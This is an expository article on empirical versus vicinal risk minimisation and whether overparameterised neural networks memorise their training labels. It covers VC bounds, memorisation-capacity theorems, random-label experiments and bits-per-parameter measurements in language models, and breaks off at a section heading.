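# Empirical and vicinal risk minimisation, and why large networks can memorise their training data

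## Training on a finite sample and the argument against it

Most neural-network training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses, from the available models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) is a variant that chooses the model with the lowest average loss on artificial examples generated close to each training example. One well-known argument for preferring VRM is that a large network can satisfy ERM simply by memorising its training data.

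### Loss, risk and the sample

Both rules belong to supervised learning, in which a program receives inputs paired with labels and must find a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses the stock example of a classifier that distinguishes photographs of cats from those of dogs. An input $x$ is the list of a photograph's pixel values, its label $y$ is −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and the training set holds $n$ such pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_n,y_n)$. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how wrong the prediction $f(x)$ is. For classification, the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For real-valued labels, people mostly use the squared difference.

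The usual assumption is that training pairs and future pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution $P$. The expected risk of a function is its average loss over that distribution:

$$R(f)=\int \ell(f(x),y)\,dP(x,y).$$

With the 0-1 loss this is just the probability that $f$ gets a fresh photograph wrong. It is the number anyone training a classifier wants to make small, and nobody can compute it, because nobody has $P$. What they have is the sample. ERM therefore replaces $P$ with the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example and none anywhere else:

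$$P_\delta=\frac{1}{n}\left(\delta_{(x_1,y_1)}+\dots+\delta_{(x_n,y_n)}\right).$$

Each $\delta_{(x_i,y_i)}$ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at a single spot, here the $i$-th training example. Averaging the loss over a sum of point masses turns the integral into something a computer can add up, the empirical risk:

$$R_\delta(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

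Training means searching for a function that makes this sum small, within a class of candidates such as all the functions one network can compute with different weights.

### Capacity, and when the guarantee runs out

The replacement is safe for a single function fixed in advance, because its average loss on $n$ independent examples approaches its expected risk as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. But training picks the function based on how well it does on those same examples. To trust the result, we want the empirical and expected risks to be close for every function in the class at once. Whether they are depends on the capacity of the class, meaning how rich a set of labelings it can fit. The standard measure of capacity for two-label problems is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce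 every possible labeling. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, since they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen.

Belkin gives the representative form of the classical result. With high probability over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R(f)-R_\delta(f)<O^*\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{cap}(\mathcal{H})}{n}}\right),$$

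where $O^*$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Ignoring the hidden factors, a class of capacity 100 with 10,000 examples has a gap of at most 0.1. Raise the capacity to 10,000 and the limit becomes 1, which every classifier meets, since none can be wrong more than all the time. The classical advice, under the name of structural risk minimisation, was to enlarge the class only until the improving fit and the growing capacity term balanced.

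A network is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable parameters to fit any labels on the training inputs. With two possible labels, its VC dimension is then at least $n$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for these networks. Many authors use the quicker test of counting parameters. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls a model overparameterised if it has many more parameters than there are data points. But the count is only a rough guide to capacity. A classifier that outputs the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, combine very many parameters with a low VC dimension. Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, valued them for this reason.

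### Interpolation and memorisation

A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. It memorises a label when it fits one that could not have been predicted from the other examples. "Memorisation" can also mean storing whole inputs, such as phone numbers that a language model can reproduce from its training text. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from fitting arbitrary or noisy labels, which is the sense that matters for the argument against ERM.

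Feldman gave label memorisation a formal definition. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $S$ the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training, for instance the initial weights. In words: how much more often does the trained model get example $i$ right when example $i$ was in the training set? Feldman counts a label as memorised when the value exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5.

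A decent classifier correctly labels an ordinary, clearly lit photograph of a cat whether or not the photograph was in the training set, so its memorisation value is near zero even if the classifier interpolates. When labels are assigned at random from ten classes, a network that fits them all gets example $i$ right with probability 1 if it trained on it and 1/10 if it did not, so every label has a memorisation value of 0.9. A model can therefore interpolate without much memorisation, and it can also memorise without interpolating if it fits some of the mislabelled examples and misses others.

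Feldman also points out that the average memorisation value, in expectation over training sets, equals the expected generalisation gap. With random labels, training error is 0 and error on new data is 90%, so the gap is 0.9, the same as the average memorisation value. The case against ERM depends on whether error on new data would have been lower if training had left the unpredictable labels unfitted, and neither the gap nor the average memorisation value is enough to determine that.

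### The argument of 2017

Hongyi Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, put the case against ERM at the front of a paper on a new training method, mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples. They needed only a few sentences for it and did not number the steps. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. The empirical risk depends on the model only through its behaviour at $n$ points, the training inputs.
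2. A network with about $n$ parameters can take any values at those points, so memorising the labels is one way to minimise the empirical risk.
3. Memorising causes bad behaviour away from those points.
4. A smoother stand-in for the data distribution would constrain the model between the points and so discourage memorising.

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" lists three networks published between 2013 and 2015 to show that networks of the time were large enough. One used 10^6 parameters for the 5×10^4 images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Another used 10^8 for the 10^6 images of ImageNet, and a language model used 2×10^10 for a text of 10^9 words. These networks had 20, 100 and 20 parameters per example, while the argument requires only about one. Networks have since grown, and in 2021 Belkin cited one with more than 10^12 weights.

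Hongyi Zhang and co-authors also raised a theoretical objection. A 1971 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis guarantees that ERM converges as long as the size of the learning machine does not grow with the number of examples, but in practice network size had grown in proportion to the data. They called this a contradiction, which seems too strong. A network that doesn't meet the theorem's condition loses a guarantee that covers every possible $P$, but it may still do well on the particular $P$ that produces photographs.

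The empirical risk depends only on the $n$ training points, as its formula shows. A lookup table that returns the right label for each training photograph and "cat" for everything else has an empirical risk of zero, but on new photographs it does no better than always answering "cat". Something similar can happen with real networks. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks from different starting weights on the same random labels and found that they made different predictions on unseen images. Networks that had learned a natural task did not diverge in this way. So when the labels have real structure, something besides the empirical risk constrains the predictions between the training points. The 2017 argument leaves out this ingredient, which Belkin calls inductive bias, meaning the properties that make some perfectly fitting functions preferable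 to others.

As evidence that networks can memorise their training data, the mixup paper cites *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on random labels until they fitted them, and proved that a small network can fit any labels. This is strong evidence that networks are able to memorise. The premise is also carefully worded, since it calls memorising one way to minimise the risk and leaves room for others. But the conclusion also requires that networks trained on ordinary labels do memorise their training data, and that they predict worse as a result.

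The claim that memorising causes bad behaviour has the least support of the four. "Bad behaviour" could mean a higher error on fresh draws from $P$ or erratic predictions on inputs slightly off $P$, and a network might have one problem without the other. Hongyi Zhang and co-authors cite the 2014 work of Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small to see that still change a network's prediction. These are erratic predictions, but they occur in networks trained by ERM generally. Showing that memorising causes them would require comparing networks that memorise more with otherwise similar networks that memorise less.

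The mixup paper argues for the remedy more loosely than the numbered version suggests. It observes that a sum of point masses is only one of many possible estimates of $P$, and offers VRM as another, with Gaussian noise on the inputs as the example. It links this to memorising only later, as a hypothesis that artificial examples further from the real ones should make memorising harder. Smoothing defeats a lookup table, because a noisy copy of a photograph almost never matches the stored original, but it does not obviously defeat a network that gives a wrong label to a photograph and its whole neighbourhood. The paper also raises two reservations about existing forms of VRM. Someone who knows the data must decide what counts as a neighbour (for photographs, mirror images, slight rotations and mild rescalings), and every artificial example keeps the label of its original, so the method provides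 no information about the space between classes.

### Where the pieces came from

ERM had been a named principle for decades by then. In a 1991 conference paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik complained that the field had many algorithms but no clear account of the principle behind them, and discussed ERM and structural risk minimisation as two principles for solving learning problems.

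Vapnik proposed VRM later, in the second edition of his book. The preface is dated August 1999 and the copyright 2000, which is why citations give either year. He started from an observation that Hongyi Zhang and co-authors would also make, that the empirical risk comes from estimating the data density as a sum of point masses. If the density and the function being sought are both smooth near each training point, a better estimate should exist. He assumed that most points close to a training input have the same label, or nearly the same. His motive was to understand a particular kind of support vector machine solution. These machines build their answer out of kernels, bump-shaped functions centred on training points, and he was interested in solutions where the bumps have different widths at different points. He called the principle "brand new" and said that it still had to be properly analysed.

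In *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, Chapelle, Weston, Vapnik and colleagues (2000) presented VRM as a bridge between generative models, which describe how the inputs themselves are distributed, and methods like support vector machines. They credited Tong and Koller with independently hinting at the idea. They wanted to address two problems usually handled with generative models: learning from unlabelled data, and separating classes whose inputs have very different distributions. Their tests on real data used linear classifiers and small samples, from 10 to 80 cases in a breast-cancer dataset and from 500 to 2,000 handwritten digits.

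Chapelle and colleagues did not discuss memorisation in the paper, and their closest remark was about capacity. They wrote that the capacity of the class of functions is the crucial factor under ERM, whereas under VRM the quality of the density estimate also matters, so even the class of all possible functions can yield a good solution if the estimate is close enough to $P$. They added that they did not fully understand the method theoretically.

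Seventeen years later, in 2017, Hongyi Zhang and co-authors used the memorisation argument as a second justification for VRM. The first justification was that VRM gives a better density estimate, which may help small models as well as large ones and doesn't depend on whether they memorise. The 2017 argument holds only if large networks trained by ERM memorise their training data and perform worse as a result.

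The argument's central idea still appears in recent work. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) opens its review of earlier work by stating that having more parameters than training samples lets networks memorise the data instead of reaching solutions that generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that the success of overparameterised models is neither peculiar to neural networks nor hard to explain. Wilson objects to the use of VC dimension, which counts against a model every labelling that its class could fit, however unlikely training is to produce it. Other long-standing bounds depend on the particular function that training finds. Under those bounds, a network with millions of weights can have a good guarantee if it fits the data and its weights compress into a small file.

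## Why a large network can fit any set of labels

The mixup paper's argument against ERM begins with the premises that the empirical risk depends on the model only through its outputs at the $n$ training inputs, and that a network with about $n$ parameters can produce any outputs there. Both hold exactly for a small network that a reader can solve by hand. This network comes from a theorem that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proved alongside their experiments with random labels. The theorem states that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions.

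### A network that fits any labels

The network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. It computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and there are $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, for a total of $2n+d$ numbers. In the proof, $a$ is chosen first, then the thresholds, then the output weights.

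Start with a direction $a$, and write $t_i=a\cdot x_i$ for the position of the $i$-th input along it. Two inputs land on the same position only if $a$ is perpendicular to the difference between them. A finite number of such perpendicular planes cannot fill the space, so almost any random direction keeps all the inputs apart. Number the inputs so that $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$, and place one threshold just before each:

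$$b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n.$$

The first input now exceeds only the first threshold, the second input exceeds the first two, and so on. Every other unit outputs zero, so the requirement $f(x_i)=y_i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} w_j\,(t_i-b_j)=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

This is a triangular system. The first equation contains only $w_1$, the second contains only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each later equation adds one new unknown. The coefficient of the new unknown is $t_i-b_i$, which is positive, so each equation can be solved for that unknown, whatever label is on the right-hand side.

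Take three inputs on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and put the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The equations are

$$\begin{aligned}0.5\,w_1&=1\\ 1.5\,w_1+0.5\,w_2&=0\\ 2.5\,w_1+1.5\,w_2+0.5\,w_3&=1\end{aligned}$$

and the weights are 2, −6 and 10. The network fits all three labels, so its empirical risk is zero. But at 1.5 it outputs 2, at 2.5 it outputs −2, and at 4 it outputs 7, although no label lay outside the range from 0 to 1.

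Changing the middle label to 1 makes all three labels the same. Solving again gives weights 2, −4 and 4, and the empirical risk is again zero. The network outputs 2 at an input of 1.5, 0 at 2.5 and 3 at 4, although most people would guess 1 for any new input.

The position of the thresholds causes these swings. If the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2 instead (a threshold can equal the previous input without breaking the triangular pattern), the three labels of 1 give weights 1, −1 and 0. The network then outputs exactly 1 for every input from 1 upwards. This flat line and the zigzag both have zero empirical risk, so minimising that risk does not favour either one.

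The count of $2n+d$ depends on every unit in the construction sharing the same vector $a$. In an ordinary fully connected network, each unit has its own $d$ input weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, count $(d+2)n$ connections for the same construction. For CIFAR-10, as Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors prepared it, $n$ is 50,000 training images and $d$ is 2,352 (28 by 28 pixels in three colours), so the two counts are about 102,000 and 118 million. The theorem also requires distinct inputs, since no function can give the same input two different labels.

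### Training on random labels

Solving a triangular system sets the weights directly. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, so it might never reach a solution of this kind. To test whether it can, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers after replacing every training label with a class drawn at random. They drew the labels once, kept them fixed throughout training, and used the same training settings as for the true labels. Because the new labels were unrelated to the images, a network could get them right only by memorising them.

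On CIFAR-10 with random labels, a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. It had 1,649,402 parameters, or 33 per training image. On the same training set, a small AlexNet reached 99.82%, a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 100%, and one with a single such layer reached 99.34%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without having its settings tuned for the task. It still fitted 91.18% with two standard restraints on overfitting, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random units during training).

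Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks still fit the training data when the images were scrambled as well. When the researchers replaced the photographs with pure noise, training began to converge sooner than it had with random labels on real photographs. They suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs from one category, which would make it easier to give them arbitrary labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which did not converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels, so whether a network can memorise its training data depends partly on how it is trained.

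In experiments with randomised labels and pixels, Attri and Guth found that the number of times a network had to see each example before it had memorised them all could go down as the dataset grew. This is a reason to doubt that a network memorises by filling in a lookup table entry by entry, since independent entries should not help one another in this way. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

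### What this does to measures of capacity

On the true labels, the small Inception network also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and it classified about 86% of the test images correctly. The same architecture, trained the same way on the same images, therefore had a generalisation gap of about 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Any bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples is the same for both runs. To be valid for the random labels, it must be at least 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the true labels.

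Rademacher complexity, a standard alternative to the VC dimension, makes the problem explicit, because its definition is almost a description of the experiment:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\frac{s_1f(x_1)+\dots+s_nf(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

The $s_i$ are random labels of 1 or −1. For each random labelling, we find the function in the class that agrees with it best, then average that agreement over labellings. If the class can fit nearly all random labels, the average is close to 1, the maximum for functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous.

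The VC bound is also vacuous for these networks, because it exceeds 1. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound's constants. With these constants, the bound for a two-class problem with 50,000 examples is below 1 only if the VC dimension is below roughly 1,100. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is roughly its number of parameters times its depth, which is in the millions for a network the size of the small Inception.

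One possible reply is that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, and that a bound should measure this "effective" class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels count against this reply. If the effective class were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small. Networks trained on random labels were bound to do badly on new data, so a small gap would mean they also did badly on the training data, but they did well on it. The reply can hold only if the effective class is allowed to depend on the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that an informative bound has to use something more, such as the margins or norms of the trained network, how far it compresses, or the geometry of the data. The compression-based bounds that Wilson defends are of this type.

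### How many parameters it takes

According to the mixup paper, a network needs about $n$ parameters to fit any labelling of $n$ training points. For arbitrary inputs, this is right up to a constant factor. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with standard units needs a number of parameters proportional to $n$ to fit every labelling of every set of $n$ points.

Yun and colleagues define a network's memorisation capacity as the largest number N such that the network can fit every labelling of every set of N distinct points. This is stricter than the VC dimension, which requires only one set of N points on which the class can produce all labellings. For two-layer ReLU networks, Yun and colleagues proved that memorisation capacity grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. This is because each unit adds one kink to the output, as in the three-point network, and labels that alternate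 along a line need about one kink per point.

Deeper networks can fit the labels with fewer units. A network with two hidden layers of about $2\sqrt{n}$ units each can fit any $n$ numbers between −1 and 1. By the same methods, three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units would be enough for a dataset the size of ImageNet. The number of parameters doesn't fall, though, because two neighbouring layers of $2\sqrt{n}$ units have $4n$ connections between them.

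Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, were the first to show that a network can memorise $n$ examples with fewer than $n$ parameters, using about $n^{2/3}$. They avoided Sontag's limit by assuming that the inputs are not too close together. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced this to $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. No construction can do much better, because a ReLU network with $W$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most order $W^2$.

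Their result puts these conditions on the data:

- Any two inputs lie at least some distance $\delta$ apart, and no input is longer than some $r$. The parameter count grows only with the logarithms of $r$ and $1/\delta$, so the separation can be quite small.
- The input dimension $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt{n}$, since a network that uses all its inputs needs at least $d$ weights.
- The labels come from a finite number of classes, which may grow as a power of $n$.

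The network is 12 units wide and about $\sqrt{n}$ layers deep. It first projects the inputs onto a line, as in the $2n+d$ construction, and stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Its weights store the points in about $\sqrt{n}$ groups of about $\sqrt{n}$ points, using two very large integers for each group. The binary digits of the first integer encode the positions of the points in the group, and those of the second encode their labels. For a given input, the network selects the integers for its group, reads their digits layer by layer until it finds the matching position, and outputs the corresponding label.

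The network still stores every label, but in the digits of fewer weights. A set of $n$ yes-or-no labels contains $n$ bits of information, and here about $\sqrt{n}$ weights hold about $\sqrt{n}$ bits each. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with $W$ weights of $B$ bits has a VC dimension of at most order $WB+W\log W$, so a network with this few weights needs this many bits in each. Real networks are trained with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and with $B$ fixed, the number of weights has to grow almost in proportion to $n$. The old rule of thumb therefore still holds for practical networks, though the mixup paper does not give this reason.

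Depth also reduces the number of parameters needed. A network with $L$ layers, where $L$ is at most $\sqrt{n}$, needs on the order of $n/L$ parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a related result for evenly spaced inputs with $C$ classes, in which the squared width times the squared depth must be of order $n\log C$. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, extended the $\sqrt{n}$ count to transformers, the architecture of current language models, for predicting one next token (a word or piece of a word) for each of $n$ sequences.

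All these results concern arbitrary labels. When the labels follow a rule, the number of parameters need not grow with $n$. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that if inputs from opposite classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, a fixed number of parameters, which depends on the distribution, is enough to fit samples of any size from it. Fitting a million true labels perfectly may therefore need much less capacity than fitting a million random ones.

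### A solution that exists and a solution that training finds

Vardi and co-authors leave open whether standard training can ever memorise $n$ examples with far fewer than $n$ parameters. A method that takes small downhill steps seems unlikely to find networks whose weights contain carefully packed digits.

Even with about $n$ parameters, it is harder to prove that training will find weights that fit the labels than to prove that such weights exist. In *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019) call the construction of Yun and co-authors delicate and say it is unclear whether gradient descent could find it. Most earlier guarantees about training assumed more hidden units per layer than training examples, often the square of the number of examples.

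Ge and colleagues reduced the parameter count to a constant times $n$, but with units that square their inputs instead of ReLUs. In their two-layer network, every local minimum of the loss has zero training error, so gradient descent with occasional random nudges cannot get stuck at a bad one. This result holds for up to $d(d+1)/2$ examples with no special alignment among them. For larger datasets, they add a fixed layer of random features in front and train only the layer behind it.

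Measurements suggest that ordinary networks can fit fewer examples than the existence theorems allow. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that under realistic training, networks perfectly fit only training sets with far fewer examples than they have parameters. It also reports that networks can fit many more correctly labelled examples than wrongly labelled ones, and that the size of this difference helps predict how well they generalise.

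A network with room to memorise its training data may still learn the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on division modulo a prime $p$, using small transformers trained on half of all possible problems. They measured how long each network took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, and how long a network of the same size took to fit an equal number of random labels. For $p=113$, there are 6,328 training problems, and random answers to them would contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimate that a network with about 55,000 parameters could store that much.

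Whether a network memorises first depends on how fast it memorises as well as on its capacity. Over a range of sizes, networks that could have stored every answer learned to divide before they would have finished memorising. Only larger networks memorised first, because they memorise faster. In a formula fitted to the results, the time to memorise grows exponentially with the fraction of its capacity that a network has to use. The formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels take up a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they take up half. On the larger primes 197 and 199, no network size tested consistently memorised first.

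### Bits per parameter in language models

Comparing the number of examples with the number of parameters is awkward for language models, because one training document contains thousands of predictions, so researchers have recently counted bits instead. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times 11=704$ bits.

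A model that gives a sequence the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Each of these sequences takes 704 bits to encode without training, so if a trained model needs only 100, it must have stored the other 604. The total stored across the training set rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

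Other papers have used different material. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used facts in invented biographies, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object". *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used random tokens again, but stored them in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model.

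| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, training all weights | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, training a LoRA adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for arithmetic problems | 0.785 |
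| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, datasets of 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |

The figures all lie within a factor of about five, but they vary with training time and with which parts of the network are trained. The model stored about two bits per parameter when it saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about one when it saw each fact 100 times. In the adapter experiments, measurements after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% below those after 256,000. Three adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter, depending on which parts of the network they modified. Since training may miss the best solution, each figure is a lower limit on what the architecture could hold.

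Basareh and colleagues found that the width a transformer needs to memorise facts grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grows exponentially with width. At the largest size, a network with 4,617 parameters outside its vocabulary table memorised 49,920 facts. But the table, which has one row for each subject and relation, held about 316,000 more parameters, 99% of the total. Counting them brings the result back to about two bits per parameter. Tuning also made a large difference. When the researchers searched only over the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts.

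In the random-label experiment, each label was drawn from ten classes and so contained about 3.3 bits, or 166,000 bits for the whole of CIFAR-10. The small Inception network had to store only a tenth of a bit per parameter. Compared with the measurements from transformers, this suggests that the network had plenty of room to spare, though the comparison is loose because the network was convolutional.

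### When training tokens outnumber parameters

A language model treats every token in its training text as a label to predict from the tokens before it. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues gave this example in 2025 and wrote that all language models of the time had at least 100 tokens per parameter. The networks in the mixup paper, by contrast, had between 20 and 100 parameters per training example.

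At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each training token. If the text were as random as the test sequences, the model could memorise about one token in 5,700. Real text is more predictable, so each token takes fewer bits to store once the model has learned the language, but even at one bit per token the model could memorise only one in 520. It therefore cannot take arbitrary values at all its training points. The calculation extrapolates from models some 400 times smaller, but a tenfold error would not change this conclusion. The premise, as the mixup paper states it, is therefore false for language models in their main phase of training.

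A model can still memorise part of its data. Morris and co-authors repeated their experiment on web text with all duplicates removed. With small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training sets grew, this became rarer, until the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. At 100 tokens per parameter, someone using the loss to guess whether an average passage had been in the training set would do little better than chance. These results concern average passages that occur once. A passage that occurs hundreds of times is more likely to be memorised, given how strongly the number of exposures affected the storage of facts.

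Parameters again outnumber training tokens in fine-tuning, when people train a finished model further on a small dataset. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each make 5 million tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model has 1,600 parameters per token. Even small adapters can memorise a lot. Tan and colleagues trained one with 550,000 parameters on 800 random sequences, and it stored 98% of their content.

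How much of that capacity training uses depends on the objective. The same researchers planted secret two-digit numbers in the answers of a fine-tuning set. With supervised fine-tuning, a form of ERM because it minimises the average loss on the given answers, the model stored 92% of the secret bits. With a reinforcement-learning method, which rewards good answers among those the model itself produces, it stored none, because it rarely or never produced a secret that could be rewarded.

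## Whether fitting every training label harms prediction

Memorising the training labels would hardly matter if it did no harm, so the mixup paper's case against ERM depends on its third premise, that memorising leads to bad behaviour away from the training data. Classical learning theory supports this premise less firmly than it appears to. Since 2016 researchers have found many models that fit every training label and still predict well. They have also found some conditions, mostly involving wrong labels, in which fitting every label clearly harms prediction.

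### What the classical theory guarantees

A class of functions has uniform convergence if a large enough sample brings the empirical and expected risks of every function in the class within any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other, with high probability and whatever the distribution $P$. ERM then works for a simple reason. Let $\hat f$ be the function with the lowest empirical risk, and $f^*$ the function in the class with the lowest expected risk. Then

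$$R(\hat f)\le R_\delta(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le R_\delta(f^*)+\varepsilon\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk.

For two-label problems, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) states that, under a technical condition on the class, this is also equivalent to every empirical risk minimiser learning the class. A finite VC dimension is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, but only for a guarantee that covers all distributions and all ways of choosing between functions that fit equally well. If the VC dimension is infinite, some minimiser fails on some distribution, but the one that training finds may still do well on photographs.

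Vapnik also proved a necessary condition that applies to one distribution at a time. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) explains that this condition is for "strict" consistency, which Vapnik introduced to rule out trivial cases, such as a class with one function that beats all the others at every point. Strict consistency requires ERM to keep working after all functions with expected risk below any level $c$ are removed, so the lowest empirical risk among the remaining functions must approach their lowest expected risk. An overparameterised network fails this test because some settings of its weights fit the whole training set and are wrong on half of all new inputs. At $c=0.5$, the lowest empirical risk is therefore zero, while the lowest expected risk is at least 0.5. The network fails even if training never finds those settings, so the failure does not show that a trained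 network will predict badly.

Noisy labels make the generalisation gap even less informative. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, so the best possible classifier has an error of 10%. A model that fits every training label has no training error, so its gap is at least 10 points however much data it is trained on, even if its predictions on new inputs are as good as possible.

### Accuracy without regularisers

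Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested the premise more directly by training networks on the true labels without the usual regularisers, which are added to limit overfitting. They switched off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (random crops of the images, in the case of CIFAR-10).

| Network and data | Regularisers in use | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Crops and weight decay | 100 | 89.05 |
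| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Crops | 100 | 89.31 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 100 | 86.03 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | None | 100 | 85.75 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | None | 100 | 52.39 |
| Large Inception, ImageNet | Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| Large Inception, ImageNet | Augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| Large Inception, ImageNet | Weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 |
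| Large Inception, ImageNet | None | 99.53 | 59.80 |

On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network fitted every training label without a regulariser and still classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Crops raised its accuracy by about three points. The network still fitted every label with crops, so the gain can't have come from preventing that. Architecture mattered far more, since the plain network also fitted every label but scored 33 points lower.

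On ImageNet, however, the last stage of fitting probably did some harm. Without regularisers, the network fitted nearly every label, but its test accuracy was 18 points lower than that of the fully regularised network, which left about 8% of labels unfitted. Its test accuracy also peaked at 63.16% and fell to 59.80% by the end of training. With weight decay alone, the fall was larger, from 72.57% to 67.18%. Both peaks are slightly inflated because they were picked using the test set. The final 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give on a thousand classes, and augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 points.

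### The smallest solution that fits

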